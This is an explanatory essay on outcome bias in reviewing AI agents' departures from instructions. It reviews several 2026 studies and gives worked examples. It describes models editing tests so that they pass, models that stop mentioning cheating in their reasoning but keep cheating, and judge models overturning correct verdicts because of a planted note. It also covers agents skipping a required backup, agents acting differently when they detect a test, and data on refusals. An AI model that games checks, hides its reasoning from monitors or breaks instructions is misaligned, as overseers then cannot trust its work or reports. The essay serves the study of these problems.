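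Both people and agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. Among people, this link was stronger after an attack (a slope of 0.066) than after a reward (0.042), while among agents it was weaker after an attack (0.036 against 0.049). So the bolder human partner took on extra blame when things went badly, but the bolder agent did not. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 with personalities the researchers had written, so other models may behave differently. How an agent assigned responsibility was also a poor predictor of how far it would compromise, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

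Many agents now write a short lesson after each task and read it before later ones, so one unlucky result could influence their decisions for a long time. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task offered two tools. Records of at least 180 runs per tool showed that the better one worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. A model read about a previous run, in which one of the tools had succeeded or failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the records, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

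After the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they read a lesson drawn from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. Yet one more failure barely changes a success rate based on so many runs.

Part of this effect may have been sensible caution. It was about 18 percentage points in tasks whose records did not show whether failures were independent, so that a model might reasonably have suspected an outage, but only 4 points where the records ruled out an outage. After reading the lesson from a failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Opus's lessons begins, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

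Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had happened to work, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is encouraging, but the models had records of how reliable each tool was and only had to compare two percentages. A model that reviews an unusual departure from instructions will rarely have such a record.

The standard instructions for writing lessons, from a system called ReasoningBank, differ for successes and failures, and those for failures call for recovery procedures. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision on what was known beforehand, and models then chose the worse tool after a chance failure 7.5% of the time, down from 11.6%. Using a single instruction for both results, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. That version changed two things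 at once, so it is unclear which mattered. Accident report forms that require a list of corrective actions may create the same difficulty for people, because an investigator who thinks the operator was merely unlucky still has to list some.

### Hints in the file

Agents produce too much work for people to check, so developers often use a judge model with tools to inspect the agent's files, run the code and query the database. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a false note could change such a judge's verdict. The note said that an expert had already reviewed the agent's work, and it gave the expert's verdict as the opposite of the one the judge had reached without the note.

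The note led a judge to change up to 40% of its correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there, then deferred to the expert and marked the agent as having failed.

An expert's opinion is some evidence, and the judge had no way of knowing that the note was false, but that opinion should count for little once the judge has checked the rows itself. In 67% and 75% of the verdicts that the note spoiled, the two Claude judges had written down the right conclusion before they overrode it. They also deferred to the note more often in runs where they had investigated for longer. These may have been the harder cases, but the pattern suggests that telling a judge to look more carefully will not solve the problem.

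Brown and colleagues did not vary how the agent's work turned out, so their study does not directly test outcome bias, but it does show how a label such as "suspected incident" might affect a review. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure led the judge to overturn more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. A confident statement that something had gone wrong influenced the judge much more than a request to check for it.

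The best remedy was a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts. With it, the note led judges to change 5% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones, down from 18%. But the note also led them to correct only 12% of their wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Grenier and colleagues found a similar drawback when people judging auditors relied less on results.

According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), judges that have to give a score before their reasons invent reasons to justify the score. In the systems it describes, requiring the reasoning before the score helped more than telling the judge what to value. A company that uses a model to review departures could easily apply this by removing earlier verdicts from the file and asking for the reasons first.

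The company should also allow for the advantage a reviewer gains from seeing the complete file. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) found that models diagnosing patients from three pieces of evidence were right 33.1% of the time when they had to choose the evidence in advance and 73.5% when they chose it in hindsight. With twelve requests in advance, they were right 52.5% of the time. A model reviewing a finished record may therefore spot the decisive test and wrongly conclude that any competent doctor would have ordered it.

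### What training on results rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices that earn a high score more likely. Developers often base the score on the final result alone, because a computer can check it. A simple version of the rule for adjusting the model is

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, R is the score and b is the average score. The last term is the direction to adjust θ to make action a more likely in situation s. An action becomes more common if it scores above average and less common if it scores below.

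Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program without editing the tests that check it. The model scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The tests pass 60% of the time after an honest repair and 95% of the time after the model edits them, and the average score across all attempts is 0.7. The average R − b, the score minus that overall average, is then −0.1 for honest repairs and +0.25 for editing the tests. Training therefore makes editing the tests more common, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model followed the instruction.

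Training a model on results differs from an investigator's outcome bias. An investigator sees one result, which may be pure luck, but luck largely averages out over thousands of training attempts. If the score weighted every harm by its true severity, this training could teach a model which departures are worth the risk. Problems arise from harms that the scoring misses or that are too rare to occur during training. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that using results to grade a model's decisions in testing is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the model has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

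Replacing the automatic check with a model judge may not help if the judge also evaluates only the answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias of model judges, called "fallacy oversight". In its example, a response argues that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would make 3.1 larger than 3.85.

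Another approach is to reward the quality of each step in the process. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a strict form of this in *MONA* (2025). An overseer scores each step by how good it looks in advance, regardless of what happens later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training on whether the program passed led the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA largely prevented this. The method is close to judging a decision on what was known at the time, and it has the same weakness. If the overseer can't see why an unusual step is a good idea, the model won't learn to take it.

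Rewarding a model for the reasons it gives is riskier. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model with penalties for written reasoning about how to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning the cheating but often continued to cheat.

### Developers' rules on departures

Developers also publish rules about whether and how their models may depart from instructions. Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to refuse work they consider wrong. If departing from what a user wants seems justified, Claude should prefer the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, to drastic unilateral action. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks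 instructions by who gave them, requires agents to stay within an agreed scope, and directs models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

None of these provisions depends on how a departure turns out. They also give a model less freedom than an American pilot has in an emergency. That is reasonable while developers have limited ways to check a model's judgement, particularly because thousands of copies may repeat the same mistake.

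The main difficulty is that stopping can be dangerous too. If an AI agent were running the chemical plant, it could report its concerns instead of skipping the valve check, but the temperature would keep rising while it waited for an answer. A rule that agents should fail a task rather than use a workaround is safest when failure does little harm.

Refusals also have drawbacks in ordinary work. In the simulations in *When Robots Say No*, a robot that always complied acted unsafely 70.2% of the time. One that refused risky commands lowered this rate to 25.8% and refused about 11 times per episode. A trained robot lowered it to 0.5% but refused about 19 times per episode.

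Training can undermine any of these rules. If a developer tells a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, but rewards it only for finishing tasks, then training rewards every successful workaround.

### Running the same decision again

Suppose a company asks an agent to reorganise its customer database. The instructions require a backup first, which costs $1,000 in computing and staff time. The agent skips the backup and the job succeeds. A manager who sees only this run will probably be pleased with the saving.

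The company's reviewers then restore the agent's instructions, memory and files to the moment before it decided, and connect it to a copy of the database. They run the job 100 times without the backup. It succeeds in 92 runs, and in the other eight it destroys records that would cost $20,000 to rebuild. The average costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

- Skipping the backup: 0.92 × 0 + 0.08 × 20 = 1.6
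- Making the backup: 1 every time

Skipping the backup is the worse choice, although a manager who sees one run has a 92% chance of seeing it save money. A failure without a backup costs 20 times as much as the backup, so skipping it would be cheaper on average only if fewer than 5% of runs failed.

A hundred runs are not quite enough to establish whether skipping the backup is cheaper. With eight failures in 100, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and skipping would be cheaper at 4%. If the reviewers ran the job 1,000 times and found 80 failures, the range would narrow to between 6.5% and 10%.

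These runs show whether skipping the backup is a good policy, but not whether the agent reasoned badly. If the company's documentation had put the failure rate at 2%, the agent would have expected an average loss of only $400 and could reasonably have thought the backup a waste of money. The error in the estimate would then have come from the documentation. The agent would still have broken an instruction, and under a rule like Microsoft's it should have made the backup or stopped.

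The reviewers can learn more about the agent by rerunning it in the same situation. If it skips the backup in 70 of 100 runs, the departure was typical of the agent in that situation. They can then change one fact at a time to test the agent's explanation. If it says it skipped the backup because the failure rate was only 2%, they can change the rate to 20%. If it still skips the backup in 70 of 100 runs, it probably wasn't relying on the failure rate. Reviewers can't do this with a human operator, who remembers the first decision and knows why they are asking.

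Restoring the situation properly takes care. The agent may have saved a lesson from its first run, which the reviewers need to remove because Nakayashiki's experiment shows that such a lesson can change the next choice. A copy of the database may also lack the live traffic or the other software that makes the real job dangerous. Some agents may recognise that they are in a test and behave more carefully than they would on the real job.

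Rare disasters are harder to assess. Suppose skipping the backup causes a loss only once in 10,000 runs, but the loss is $20 million. The average cost is $2,000 per run, twice the price of the backup. A hundred reruns would show no loss 99% of the time, and even 10,000 would miss it about 37% of the time. The reviewers would have to work out how the database could fail, as engineers do for nuclear plants, instead of counting how often it did.
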